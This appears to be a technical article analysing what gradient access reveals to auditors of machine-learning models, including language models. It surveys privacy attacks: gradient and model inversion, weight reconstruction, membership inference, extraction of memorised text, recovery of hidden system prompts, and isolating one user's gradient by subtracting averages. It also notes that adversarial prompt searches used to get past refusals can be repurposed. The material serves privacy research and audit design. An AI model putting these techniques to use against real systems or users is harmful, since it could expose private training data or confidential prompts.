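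An attacker can also use gradients on its own data to interpret gradients on someone else's. *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning* (Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who wants to know a property of a private batch, such as whether its records describe men or women. The attacker has "shadow" records, which resemble the private ones but have known properties. It computes gradients on batches of these records, trains a classifier to predict the property from the gradient, and then runs the classifier on the private batch's gradient. With only 100 shadow records from a census dataset, the attack scored 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

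The attacker uses the shadow gradients to train a classifier that infers information about a batch from its gradient. The information about the private batch comes from the private gradient. Without that gradient, the attacker can only guess the more common answer, which Li and colleagues use as their baseline. An auditor who computes gradients on their own inputs has the equivalent of the shadow gradients but no private gradient to apply the classifier to.

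### Many queries, cheaper searches and hidden weights

The chain still holds if an auditor sends millions of queries and chooses each one based on earlier answers. Each query depends on the earlier answers and the auditor's own choices, and each answer depends on the query and θ, so the training data affect the answers only through θ. More queries can bring I(D; A) closer to I(D; θ) but cannot raise it above that limit.

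If the auditor already knows something about the training data, such as that it includes a certain public dataset, the inequality limits what the auditor learns beyond that. The auditor also has to choose the queries itself, because a developer that supplies sample inputs from its training set has disclosed those examples before anyone computes a gradient.

A more serious objection is that mutual information doesn't measure how much computation it takes to extract the information. The product of two primes determines both of them, so in the information-theoretic sense anyone who has the product has the primes. But if the primes are large enough, finding them is infeasible in practice. Similarly, a model's weights might determine whether a certain record was in the training data, even though no feasible computation on the model's outputs would reveal it.

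Gradients can make such a computation practical. An auditor who sees only outputs can estimate the input gradient of a photograph by changing one pixel value at a time, which takes about 150,000 queries for a photograph with that many values. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, gets all the entries in one pass, using a few times the compute of a single query. Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* for access to weights, activations and gradients, partly because it permits "stronger attacks". The same efficiency would help an auditor who wanted to extract training data. The inequality limits what such an auditor can learn, but not how quickly. An auditor who holds the weights can run backpropagation without help, so a gradient interface gives it little it didn't already have.

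Auditors of closed models usually do not hold the weights θ, so I(D; A | θ) = 0 gives the developer little protection against them. They learn something about the weights from each answer, and so about whatever the weights retain of the training data. A parameter gradient has one entry for every weight, so it can be far more informative than an output. If the model has memorised passages of its training data, I(D; θ) is large, and so is the upper bound on what the answers can reveal about that data. The inequality still guarantees that gradient access exposes no more of the training data than handing over the weights would.

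Published assessments of auditor access are consistent with this. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on 39 experts to rate the security risks of different kinds of access. They place gradients at the deepest level of access, together with weights and training data. They rate two risks of read access to a model's internals as high, theft of the model and accidental exposure of things like weight files and architectural secrets. Their matrix lists exposure of sensitive training data under access to the datasets and does not include gradient inversion, although they stress that the list is not exhaustive.

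The conclusion also holds if the auditor asks for input gradients instead of parameter gradients. For the auditor's query, the input gradient is the error times the weights, 2.5 × (0.5, 1) = (1.25, 2.5). An auditor who also sees the prediction can divide by the error to recover the weights exactly. But the input gradient is still a function of θ and the auditor's own example, so the same chain applies.

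### When inversion fails but something leaks

Suppose the auditor now tries the input (2, 1) with the target 2. The neuron predicts 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2, so the error is zero and so is every entry of the gradient. Inversion fails because it has only zeros to divide. But the zeros do show that the neuron fits this example perfectly, as one would expect if the developer had trained on it. The fit could also be a coincidence, and the auditor cannot tell which from a single query.

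*Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (2026) turns this kind of hint into a systematic test called GradAudit. The auditor computes the parameter gradient on a candidate example, masks the entries that are mostly noise, and compares the rest with gradients on known training examples. The test relies on the fact that gradients on training examples tend to be more stable and better aligned than gradients on other examples. The auditor needs full access to the model and a small reference set of confirmed training and non-training examples.

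This is membership inference, which means testing whether a candidate example was in the training data. The auditor already has the full candidate but learns whether the developer used it. This is consistent with the argument about inversion, because the information comes from D through θ, and I(D; θ) is not zero. The argument shows only that the auditor cannot use gradient inversion to recover a record it has never seen. A developer would be overclaiming if it cited the argument as proof that the auditor's gradients contain no information about the training data.

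### Gradient inversion and model inversion

*Model inversion* has a similar name and also reconstructs training data, but it is a different family of attacks that starts from a trained model. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024) defines it as using such a model, possibly with some prior knowledge, to recover as much private information about the training set as possible. For example, to attack a face recognition model, the attacker starts with a random image, computes how the model's confidence that the image shows a particular person varies with each pixel, adjusts the pixels to raise that confidence, and repeats. If the attack works, the image ends up looking like that person.

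Both attacks search for an input x′, but they minimise different things:

- Gradient inversion minimises ‖∇θ L(θ; x′, y′) − g‖², the squared distance between the dummy example's parameter gradient and an observed gradient g.
- Model inversion minimises L(θ; x′, y), the loss on the dummy input when the attacker has chosen the label y. This loss is low when the model is confident that x′ belongs to class y.

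In gradient inversion, the attacker gets the gradient g from someone else, and g contains information about the private data. Model inversion has no such term. Its attacker computes input gradients on its own dummy images and uses them only to decide how to change the pixels. Many versions add a generative model to keep the images realistic.

An attacker who wants an input typical of the label 2 can choose any point where the single neuron predicts 2, such as (2, 1) or (0, 2). Gradient inversion recovered the client's private example (3, −1) exactly, but searching for points where the neuron predicts 2 would miss it, because the neuron predicts 0.5 for it even though its label is 2.

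| | Gradient inversion | Model inversion |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker start from? | A parameter gradient computed on secret examples, and usually the weights | A trained model |
| What does the search try to match? | That gradient | A class or output that the attacker picks |
| What does it return? | The examples behind the gradient | Inputs that the model treats as typical of the class |
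| Does it work on an untrained network? | Yes | No, because the weights contain nothing about the data |
| Can an auditor of a finished model use it to recover training data? | No, if the auditor has only gradients on its own inputs | Sometimes |

Some authors distinguish gradient inversion from model inversion. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) treats gradient inversion as a separate attack and calls the training gradient its "defining observable". Li and colleagues sort privacy attacks by where the information leaks. They put model inversion under leakage from weights and outputs, and reconstruction from a client's gradient under leakage from gradients.

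Other papers do not separate gradient inversion from model inversion. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses*, count gradient inversion as a type of model inversion and print the gradient-matching formula under model inversion attacks that use parameters. They also attribute model inversion in general to networks overfitting or memorising their training data. This explains well how someone can recover a face from a trained face recogniser, but it does not explain gradient inversion, which works on untrained networks. *On the utility and protection of optimization with differential privacy* (2022) likewise describes both in a section on model inversion.

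Papers also confuse the two in the other direction, by treating model inversion as evidence about what gradients contain. *Real-Time Privacy Risk Measurement with Privacy Tokens for Gradient Leakage* (2025) lists model inversion, gradient inversion and membership inference as ways of "extracting private information from gradients". *Deep leakage from gradients* (2023), which shares its title with the 2019 paper that introduced gradient matching, notes that model inversion produces "similar alternatives (rather than the original data)" and works only when the members of a class are alike. It then cites the attack as a sign that information in gradients is at risk. Huang and colleagues credit an earlier team with "a model inversion attack that exploits gradients" and treat it as a foundation for work on gradient leakage.

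None of these papers is about outside auditors. In federated learning, the loose wording does little harm because the server has both the weights and the clients' gradients, so it can try every attack on the list. The warning that "attackers can reconstruct training data from gradients" is true of gradients computed on the training data. When someone applies it to an audit without that condition, it wrongly suggests that a gradient computed on the auditor's own sentence contains the developer's records.

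Still, as others have warned, someone with gradient access to a finished model may be able to reconstruct training data. One way is model inversion, which takes much less computation with input gradients and can recover a likeness of a single training example. Abdelghafar and colleagues trained a small network to recognise faces and scored each photograph by how far its training gradients stood out from the others'. When they ran model inversion on the person whose photographs scored highest, the result matched the photograph with the highest score in the dataset. After they removed that photograph and retrained the network, the reconstruction became much worse, while accuracy fell only from 95.3% to 94.2%. For the person with the lowest scores, the attack produced a poor likeness. Training for a single pass over the data did not protect the most exposed person.

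This was a small network in which each class was one person, which suits model inversion unusually well. Yang and colleagues point out that model inversion often needs only a model's outputs or intermediate features, so gradient access is not strictly necessary. A developer that withholds gradients can make the search slower and require more computation, but the weights still contain whatever the model has retained of the photograph.

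## What an auditor's own gradients can reveal about parameters and memorised data

A gradient that an auditor computes on its own input depends on the model's weights but contains nobody else's example. With enough of these gradients, the auditor may be able to work out the weights, or detect and extract training data that the weights have memorised. The gradients can't reveal more about the training data than the weights themselves would. They mainly make extraction easier, and how much easier varies greatly between attacks.

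### Reconstructing the weights

One input gradient is enough to recover all the weights of a linear model, as with the single neuron. With outputs alone, the auditor would need one query per input feature, or 784 queries for images of 28 × 28 pixels.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons:

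f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · max(Aᵢ·x, 0)

Here Aᵢ stands for the input weights of neuron i and wᵢ for its output weight. For each neuron, a flat boundary separates the inputs that turn it on from those that turn it off. Between boundaries the function is linear, so the input gradient is constant and equals the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the neurons that are on. When the input crosses one neuron's boundary, the gradient changes by exactly that neuron's wᵢAᵢ.

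The two-neuron network f(x) = 2·max(x₁, 0) − 3·max(x₂, 0) has input gradient (2, 0) at (1, −1), where only the first neuron is on, and (2, −3) at (1, 1), where both are on. The difference, (0, −3), is the second neuron's input weights, (0, 1), multiplied by its output weight, −3.

The algorithm draws a random line through the input space and uses binary search to find each point on it where the gradient changes. This gives wᵢAᵢ for every neuron, but the auditor does not yet know on which side of its boundary each neuron is active. To find out, the auditor solves a set of linear equations built from 2h ordinary outputs, where h is the number of hidden neurons.

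Milli and colleagues proved that this procedure recovers a network computing the same function, with high probability, in O(h log h) queries. They assume that the vectors Aᵢ have length 1, that no two are parallel, and that they are linearly independent. The first two conditions don't exclude any functions, because anyone can rescale or merge neurons without changing the function. The third is a restriction because it rules out a hidden layer wider than the input. The number of queries does not depend on d, the number of input features. The network has dh + h parameters and each gradient supplies d numbers, so any method needs at least roughly h queries. An output supplies only one number, so an auditor without gradients needs at least on the order of dh queries.

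For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the target's outputs and input gradients on the same images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, while a copy trained on outputs alone needed 1,000 queries. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the same architecture needed 100 gradient queries or 10,000 output queries. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, which are larger image classifiers, using gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Averaging the gradient over noisy versions of the input, as some saliency maps do, made practically no difference to the attack.

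The auditor can also use random noise instead of realistic images. With noise, the MNIST copy reached 84% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 71% after 10,000 queries that returned only outputs. Knowing the architecture matters more than realistic images, since gradients helped very little when Milli and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11. These experiments measured accuracy, and matching the original's accuracy is a weaker result than the theorem's. A copy that classifies digits as well as the original does not necessarily have the same weights or retain the same training examples.

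Parameter gradients also reveal information about the weights, though less than their length suggests. In the two-neuron network at (1, 1), the derivative of the output with respect to the first neuron's input weights is 2 × (1, 1), and for the second neuron it is −3 × (1, 1). The auditor knows the input, so it can divide it out to recover the output weights, 2 and −3. The derivatives with respect to the output weights are the neurons' activations, 1 and 1. The gradient therefore has six entries but gives the auditor only four new numbers. In general, the parameter gradient of this kind of network, with d inputs and h hidden neurons, has dh + h entries but at most 2h new numbers, because the other entries can be calculated from these and the known input.

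*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) compares 25 attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, including input gradients. One of them, MEGEX, copies an image classifier using queries it generates itself instead of real images. On CIFAR-10, the copy reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, whereas an attack using only the model's outputs took 20 million. Oksuz and colleagues caution that 2.5 million is still a large number of queries, so not every gradient interface is easy to exploit, and that the savings can shrink as the target model becomes more complex.

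The 25 attacks all concern images, tables, graphs or sensor readings, and none targets a language model. We can still estimate the minimum number of queries needed to recover a language model's weights by comparing the number of weights with the number of gradient entries each query returns. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and embeddings with 4,096 coordinates, the input gradient has about 4 million entries, so a model with 7 billion weights would take at least 1,700 such queries. The real number could be far higher, because this estimate assumes that every entry is new information and that someone has an algorithm for using it. The evidence supports treating gradient access as a serious risk to the secrecy of small models, while the risk to large language models is plausible but undemonstrated.

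### Testing whether a candidate was in the training data

The candidate in a membership inference test might be a news article the auditor already has. Examples in the training data are *members*, and all others are *non-members*. Researchers often score a test by its AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

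The simplest gradient test measures the size of the parameter gradient on the candidate example. *ImpMIA* (2025) credits Nasr and colleagues with showing in 2019 that this was the most informative signal available to someone with the weights. Training drives the gradients on training examples towards zero, so an unusually small gradient suggests that the candidate was in the training data.

For a single neuron, the gradient adds nothing to what the auditor can work out from the prediction. In a larger model, the gradient also depends on the hidden layers and has a direction as well as a size. Abdelghafar and colleagues illustrate why direction matters by fitting a line to seven points. Six of the gradients pull the line one way and the seventh pulls it the other way, so the seventh point leaves the most distinctive trace on the fit. A test based on loss ranks three other points as more exposed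 because they lie closer to the line. However, recognising that a gradient is unusual requires the gradients of the other points, which the developer can compute but an outside auditor usually cannot.

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, argue that the best possible test needs the weights. Researchers had relied on a 2019 proof by Sablayrolles and colleagues that outputs are enough. The proof assumes that the probability of ending training with weights w depends only on the training loss:

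p(w) ∝ exp(−(1/T) Σᵢ ℓ(w, zᵢ))

Here ℓ(w, zᵢ) is the loss on training record zᵢ, and T sets how random the training is. Adding a record z to the training set multiplies the right-hand side by exp(−ℓ(w, z)/T). The final weights therefore depend on z only through its loss, which an auditor can calculate from the output.

Suri and colleagues show that ordinary SGD does not satisfy this assumption, because it takes steps of a fixed size and stops after a finite number of them. In their formula for the optimal test, the score also depends on the record's gradient and on the *Hessian* H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Two terms do most of the work:

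- ‖H⁻¹∇ℓ(w, z)‖² measures how far the record would move the weights if training gave it more influence.
- (H⁻¹∇L₀(w)) · (H⁻¹∇ℓ(w, z)) measures whether the other training records, whose total loss is L₀, would move the weights in the same direction.

Comparing z's gradient with those of the other training records gives information about membership that an output does not. At a minimum of the loss, the gradients of all the training records add up to zero (ignoring any penalty on large weights). The gradients of the other records therefore add up to the negative of z's gradient if z is a member, and to zero if it is not.

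Suri and colleagues built an attack from the formula and tested it on small networks. On a dataset of shopping records, with a network of 32 hidden neurons, their attack had an AUC of 0.703, compared with 0.644 for LiRA, a leading attack that uses only the model's outputs, and 0.531 for a simple loss test. When limited to wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, their attack found 13.7% of members and LiRA found 4.7%. LiRA did slightly better on handwritten digits.

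The comparison is uneven because the new attack knows every training record except the candidate. To check whether this explained the gain, Suri and colleagues also ran an outputs-only attack with the same knowledge on a smaller version of the shopping data. It scored 0.737 and the new attack scored 0.791, so the weights probably add something. But the new attack performed far worse when they relaxed the assumption that it knows the other records. They also consider it impractical in most settings because the Hessian has as many rows and columns as the model has weights. They leave open how far the best test with weights could outperform the best test without them. For now, the method suits a developer auditing its own small model better than an outside auditor.

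### Membership tests on large language models

Membership inference is hard on language models even with a strong attack that uses only the model's outputs. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to run LiRA on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. LiRA compares the candidate's loss under the target model with its loss under reference models, some trained with the candidate and some without. When the target had seen each example once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Repetition made members easier to detect. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

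Reported scores for gradient tests are sometimes much higher. In *From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attach small trainable matrices to the model's layers and compute the matrices' gradients on a candidate text, without applying the update. They summarise each gradient matrix with eight statistics describing how large the entries are, where the largest ones lie, and how concentrated they are. They then train a small classifier on labelled examples to distinguish members from non-members. Members tend to have smaller gradients that are more concentrated in a few entries.

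The table compares this method with Min-K%, a test that uses only the model's outputs and is based on the least likely tokens in a text. The target is Pythia 6.9B, an open language model.

| Benchmark | AUC of Min-K% (token probabilities) | AUC of Zhang and colleagues' method (gradients) |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| BookMIA | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| MIMIR, GitHub code | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| MIMIR, Wikipedia | 0.68 | 0.65 |
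| MIMIR, web pages | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The gradient test has a large advantage on WikiMIA and BookMIA and almost none on MIMIR, probably because of how the benchmarks choose their non-members. Hayes and colleagues warn that many evaluations take non-members from after the model's training cutoff, so a test can score well by recognising newer text. WikiMIA is built this way. Members and non-members are much more alike in MIMIR, and Zhang and colleagues attribute their lower scores on it to that similarity.

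The classifier also transferred poorly between datasets. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on scientific papers and tested it on WikiMIA, the AUC fell to 0.66, and the reverse gave 0.68. An auditor would therefore need the candidate text, access to gradients, and a set of confirmed members and non-members resembling the candidate. That set is the hardest to get without the developer's help. Zhang and colleagues partly avoided the need for it by using an outputs-only test to label the classifier's training examples. On WikiMIA, this gave an AUC of 0.80 for Pythia, compared with 0.70 for the outputs-only test alone, but the benchmark's weakness affects both figures.

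Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, use the gradient to change the model instead of measuring the gradient itself. They take one step that increases the loss on the candidate, then compare the model's loss, token scores and internal activations before and after. A classifier uses the changes to predict whether the candidate was in the training data. An auditor could run much of this test without receiving a gradient if the developer offered a fine-tuning service that could take such a step and return the results.

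Their experiments provide little evidence about pretraining data, however, because Ranjan and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on the members until it had strongly memorised them. The non-members were questions paired with wrong answers or with facts from after the model's training, so the classifier may have learned to separate familiar true statements from false or unfamiliar ones. Ranjan and colleagues also describe the signs of membership inconsistently. They report smaller changes for members in the abstract but predict more noticeable ones in the method section.

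Like GradAudit, the test for models that handle images and text, both methods need labelled examples as well as the candidate. Tests that need only the model's written answers have meanwhile improved. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes one that gives the model the beginning of a candidate, samples several continuations, and measures how much they overlap with the rest of the text. It performed as well as leading white-box tests or better, though it worked less well on newer models such as GPT-4o. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) estimates word probabilities from a model's text output. On GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, this method found 42% of members on average while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members.

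Access to gradients gives an auditor a new signal of whether a particular example was in the training data, but it doesn't necessarily make the auditor's conclusions more accurate. Gradients show the clearest advantages on small models or on benchmarks that make membership inference too easy.

### Searching for prompts that draw out memorised text

Extraction returns text rather than the yes or no of a membership test. *DE-COP* (2024) gives two common definitions of memorisation. A passage is *discoverable* if the model, given its beginning, continues with the rest word for word. It is *extractable* if some prompt makes the model produce it when the model always picks the most likely next token. To show that a passage is extractable, an auditor has to find such a prompt, and there are too many possible prompts to try them all.

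Input gradients can guide the search for a prompt that makes a model reproduce a memorised passage. *MemHunter* (2024) adapts the adversarial search that auditors use to get past a model's refusals, replacing the forbidden answer with the memorised passage as the target. In both searches, the auditor can use the gradient to test far fewer prompt changes than trial and error would require.

If an auditor searches for a prompt that makes the model produce a particular passage, a successful search returns text the auditor already had, as with gradient inversion. Success is still evidence that the model memorised the passage, but a long, heavily optimised prompt could contain much of the information in the output. To rule this out, the auditor can use prompts much shorter than the passage and check how easily the same search produces similar passages that the developer could not have used in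 training.

An auditor who knows only part of a passage can search for a prompt that reveals more of it. For example, the auditor might optimise a prompt to produce the first paragraph of a private letter and then let the model continue. The auditor can also search without a target text. *Retracing the Past* (2025) describes attacks that look for inputs that make the model highly uncertain about its next token, because models in this state more often produce memorised text. The attacks used no knowledge of the training data and achieved verbatim extraction rates of up to 22.2% on Llama 2 70B and 16.0% on Llama 1 65B. Uncertainty is a differentiable function of the prompt's embeddings, so an auditor with input gradients could in principle calculate which changes would increase it. The auditor would still need to compare the output with a reference, such as a large collection of web pages,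 to tell memorised passages from invented ones.

An auditor can also test for memorised text without gradients. *Alpaca against Vicuna* (2024) uses a second language model to turn a training passage into a question, try several rewordings as prompts on the target model, and improve the ones that bring the answer closest to the passage. This method needs only the target model's outputs and the training passage itself.

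An example that a membership test misses may still be extractable. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract an example and how well the membership test LiRA identified it as a member.

### Reconstructing training images from the final weights

Extraction through prompts requires a model that generates text, but in 2022 Haim and colleagues used a property of how training ends to reconstruct training images from the weights of an image classifier, without querying the model or using any other data. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes the attack and extends it to other optimizers.

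Suppose a network sorts images into two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1, and assigns each image a score f(x; θ) whose sign is the predicted class. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the weights larger. The weights keep growing, but under suitable conditions their direction settles. For gradient descent, the direction approaches one that satisfies

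θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇θ f(xᵢ; θ)

The finished weights are then a weighted sum of parameter gradients on the training images. The coefficients λᵢ are never negative and can be nonzero only for images on the *margin*, which the network classifies correctly by the smallest amount.

For a linear classifier, the equation gives only a weighted sum of the training images, which is not enough to recover them. A network with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons gives one such sum per neuron, and each sum includes only the margin images that activate that neuron. If only one margin image activates a neuron, the neuron's input weights are a multiple of that image.

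The attacker starts with random candidate images and coefficients, computes the right-hand side of the equation, and adjusts the candidates until the result matches the weights. This is almost the same procedure as gradient matching, with the trained weights in place of a client's gradient. The attacker computes all the gradients on dummy images, so the information about the training data comes from θ.

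Habani and colleagues compared SGD, Adam and Muon to test whether the choice of optimizer affects how much the weights leak about the training data. Muon is a newer optimizer that adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that it acts with similar strength in every direction. The networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU neurons and trained on 500 images, and the attack used 1,000 candidates. The scores below measure structural similarity (SSIM) between a reconstruction and its closest training image, averaged over the 30 best matches. Habani and colleagues consider an image recognisable if it scores above 0.4.

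| Task | Muon | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even digits | 0.431 | 0.346 | 0.249 |
| CIFAR-10, vehicles or animals | 0.551 | 0.229 | 0.138 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 0.534 | 0.383 | 0.207 |

The paper's explanation is that the optimizers lead to different versions of the equation. With SGD, the candidate images' gradients have to reproduce the direction of the entire weight vector. With Muon, they have to match the directions that each weight matrix amplifies most. With Adam, in an idealised form, they only have to match the positions and signs of the weights with the largest absolute value. Adam's condition cannot single out the real images because too many sets of images satisfy it.

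By this reasoning, SGD should leak most because its condition is the most specific, but that condition holds only in the limit, which SGD approaches slowly. In the main experiments, SGD took a million iterations to reach a training loss that Muon and Adam reached within ten thousand. When Habani and colleagues trained all the networks to the same very low loss on 100 vehicle and animal photographs, SGD scored 0.623 and Muon 0.698. With 500 photographs, the gap widened again, with SGD at 0.234 and Muon at 0.613. In a network with hidden layers of 1,000, 500 and 100 neurons, SGD and Muon were almost level, at 0.417 and 0.423. Adam scored lowest in all of these tests.

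Whether Muon ranks above SGD therefore depends on the network, the amount of data and the length of training. Adam's rank is more consistent, but Habani and colleagues give no formal guarantee of privacy. They attacked each optimizer with a different objective, and a better attack on Adam might find information that theirs missed. The scores also overstate what a real attacker could do, because choosing the 30 best reconstructions requires the original images. Without them, an attacker would have 1,000 candidates and no direct way to tell which were genuine. For every optimizer, the only recognisable reconstructions were of images at or near the margin.

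These networks were very small and were trained on at most 1,000 images until they fitted those images almost perfectly. A language model that passes once over trillions of tokens does not fit its data nearly that closely, so the results give little reason to expect that anyone could recover its training documents this way. The results are more relevant to a small classifier that a hospital has trained for a long time on a few hundred scans.

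The attack requires the final weights, the architecture and the type of optimizer. It doesn't require training examples or intermediate checkpoints, although additional checkpoints would give an attacker more information. An auditor who has downloaded such a classifier can attempt the attack without the developer's cooperation. An auditor with only a gradient interface would first have to reconstruct the weights, which is most feasible for the same small networks.

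## Inputs the auditor knows only in part

An auditor learns nothing new from inverting a gradient only if they supplied the whole input and the whole target. Some audits don't meet that condition. The developer might add its own text to the auditor's, withhold the examples or the correct answers, or train on the auditor's examples together with other people's. The developer could also be the one inverting gradients, if it sees those computed on test questions that the auditor wants to keep secret.

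### Hidden system prompts

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's text, and many developers keep theirs confidential. Suppose an auditor requests the parameter gradient for a question through an interface that adds such a prompt. The model processes the prompt and the question as one sequence. Even if the loss covers only the auditor's tokens, the model's predictions of those tokens depend on the prompt through the attention layers, so the gradient does too.

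In the earlier span test example, the gradient's columns lay in a plane containing the token vectors (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1). If the auditor typed the first token and the hidden prompt supplied the second, they already know one vector in the plane. The auditor then tests the rest of the vocabulary and finds that (0, 1, 1) also lies in the plane.

Some features of a system prompt help the attacker. In models that generate text, the attacks rebuild a sequence from its first token, so they recover the prompt before the question. The prompt and the question also form a single sequence, which is easier to recover than a batch of short ones. With a little noise in the gradient (a standard deviation of 0.00005), Kalikman and colleagues' TIGER attack scored 91.2 on one passage of 128 tokens and 39.7 on eight passages of 16. The main obstacle is the span test's limit on the combined length of the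 prompt and the question.

The span test also needs the model's token vectors and early layers, which an auditor of a closed model usually lacks. The gradient of the embedding table could make them unnecessary. This table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and unless the model reuses it to produce its outputs, only the rows for tokens in the input have nonzero gradients. An auditor who received this gradient could exclude the rows for its own tokens and identify the prompt's remaining tokens from the other nonzero rows, though not their order. Kalikman and colleagues exclude the embedding layer from what their attacker sees.

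This case is inferred from attacks on federated clients, where the hidden text was training data. Researchers have, however, recovered hidden prompts without any gradients, so a developer can't rely on withholding gradients to keep its prompt secret. Morris and Zhao (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, trained a system to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the probabilities a model gives each possible next token. Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the probabilities from several generation steps. They recovered prompts exactly 2 to 3.5 times as often as earlier methods, in one case raising the rate from 17% to 60%. Their method also worked well on system prompts, which are harder to recover. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) considers a user who adds queries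 to the system prompt and collects the outputs.

### Test sets and user logs the auditor cannot read

An auditor might want gradients on data that the developer won't hand over. For example, it could ask for the gradient on each question in the developer's private test set, or on users' conversations, because unusually small gradients might mean that the model was trained on that data.

Here the auditor is in the same position as a federated server, and if it also holds the weights, it can use the same attacks. The experiments on federated clients are direct evidence of the risk because the calculation is the same whether the text belongs to a client or to a developer's user.

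The developer might return only the average gradient over many conversations, which together contain far too many tokens for the span test. This protects a single conversation only if the auditor cannot isolate its gradient from the average. If the auditor can choose which conversations to include, it can request the average over 1,000 conversations, then the average over the same set with one left out. Subtracting 999 times the second average from 1,000 times the first gives the gradient of the omitted conversation.

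Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) demonstrated a similar trick in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*. Their server received only the combined update from all the devices in a round, and each device added a little noise. The server filled the round with one real user and fake devices that returned zeros. The combined update was then that user's gradient with only that user's share of the noise, which was too small to hide the data. Boenisch and colleagues reconstructed images and text from this update.

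Their server also tampered with the model's weights to make the gradient leak more. An auditor who can fine-tune or edit the model before requesting gradients on hidden data could do the same. Editing the model is a normal part of a white-box audit and is harmless when the auditor supplies all the examples, but it makes the auditor an active attacker if the examples belong to someone else.

### Hidden targets and rewards

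Sometimes the auditor knows the input but not its label, the answer the developer counts as correct. Suppose the auditor sends the input (1, 2) to the neuron with weights (0.5, 1), and the developer computes the loss against the hidden label. The prediction is 2.5. If the bias gradient is −1.5, the error is also −1.5, so the label, which was the only unknown, must be 4.

A language model leaks a secret answer much as the classifiers in *iDLG* leak labels, with tokens in place of classes. Each token has its own row of weights in the output layer. When the loss covers a single position, the gradient for the correct token's row points in the opposite direction from the gradients for all the other rows. For a longer answer, the gradient sums over several positions, which makes the answer harder to recover, but the auditor already knows the question and so only has to search over answers.

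The secret could also be a reward, the score that guides a model in reinforcement learning. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, the gradient for a response is the reward multiplied by the gradient of the response's log-probability. An auditor who has the weights and the response can compute the log-probability gradient and divide by it to get the reward. Each query reveals only one reward, but after enough queries the auditor could train an approximate copy of the developer's reward model. This conclusion also rests on reasoning, and more elaborate training methods would complicate the division.

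A gradient can reveal which examples a hidden loss includes. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*, studied a system in which a data owner trained a model with the help of an untrusted cloud server. The owner sent the server protected activations 80 rows at a time, 32 real and 48 decoys, then computed the loss privately and returned the gradients. Because the loss ignored the decoys, their gradients were exactly zero, and the server could pick out the real rows every time. The system had passed an earlier privacy check that examined only the activations.

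Reading the text behind those rows was much harder. The attack identified only about one more token in a hundred than always guessing the most common token would. Limiting the size of the gradients and adding noise stopped the leak with very little harm to the model, although Politis and Pappas did not test attacks that combine several training steps. An auditor who receives a separate gradient for each of its inputs could similarly learn which inputs the developer leaves out of its secret grading.

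### Canaries in privacy audits

Some privacy auditors add their own examples, called *canaries*, to a model's training data and test whether they can detect these canaries afterwards. They usually do this to check a claim of *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result. Under this limit, adding or removing one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

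DP-SGD, the standard way to train with differential privacy, clips the gradient of each example in a batch, shortening any gradient longer than a fixed length C to that length. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise to every entry of the sum.

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) shows how to audit this method without training the model hundreds of times. A coin flip decides whether each canary goes into the training data, and the auditor later guesses each result. If the training satisfies ε = 1, each guess has at most about a 73% chance of being right, so a much higher success rate would disprove the claim.

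In the white-box version, the auditor sees the weights after every step. It computes each canary's gradient at that step and measures how closely the change in the weights aligns with that gradient. Steinke and colleagues used 5,000 canaries in a training set of 50,000 small photographs. For a model with a theoretical guarantee of ε = 8, they showed that the true value was at least 3.5.

The auditor knows the canaries completely, but it sees gradients that also depend on everyone else's examples. Dividing the change in the weights by the negative of the learning rate gives the noisy sum for that step. If the auditor knows which canaries were in the batch, it can subtract their gradients:

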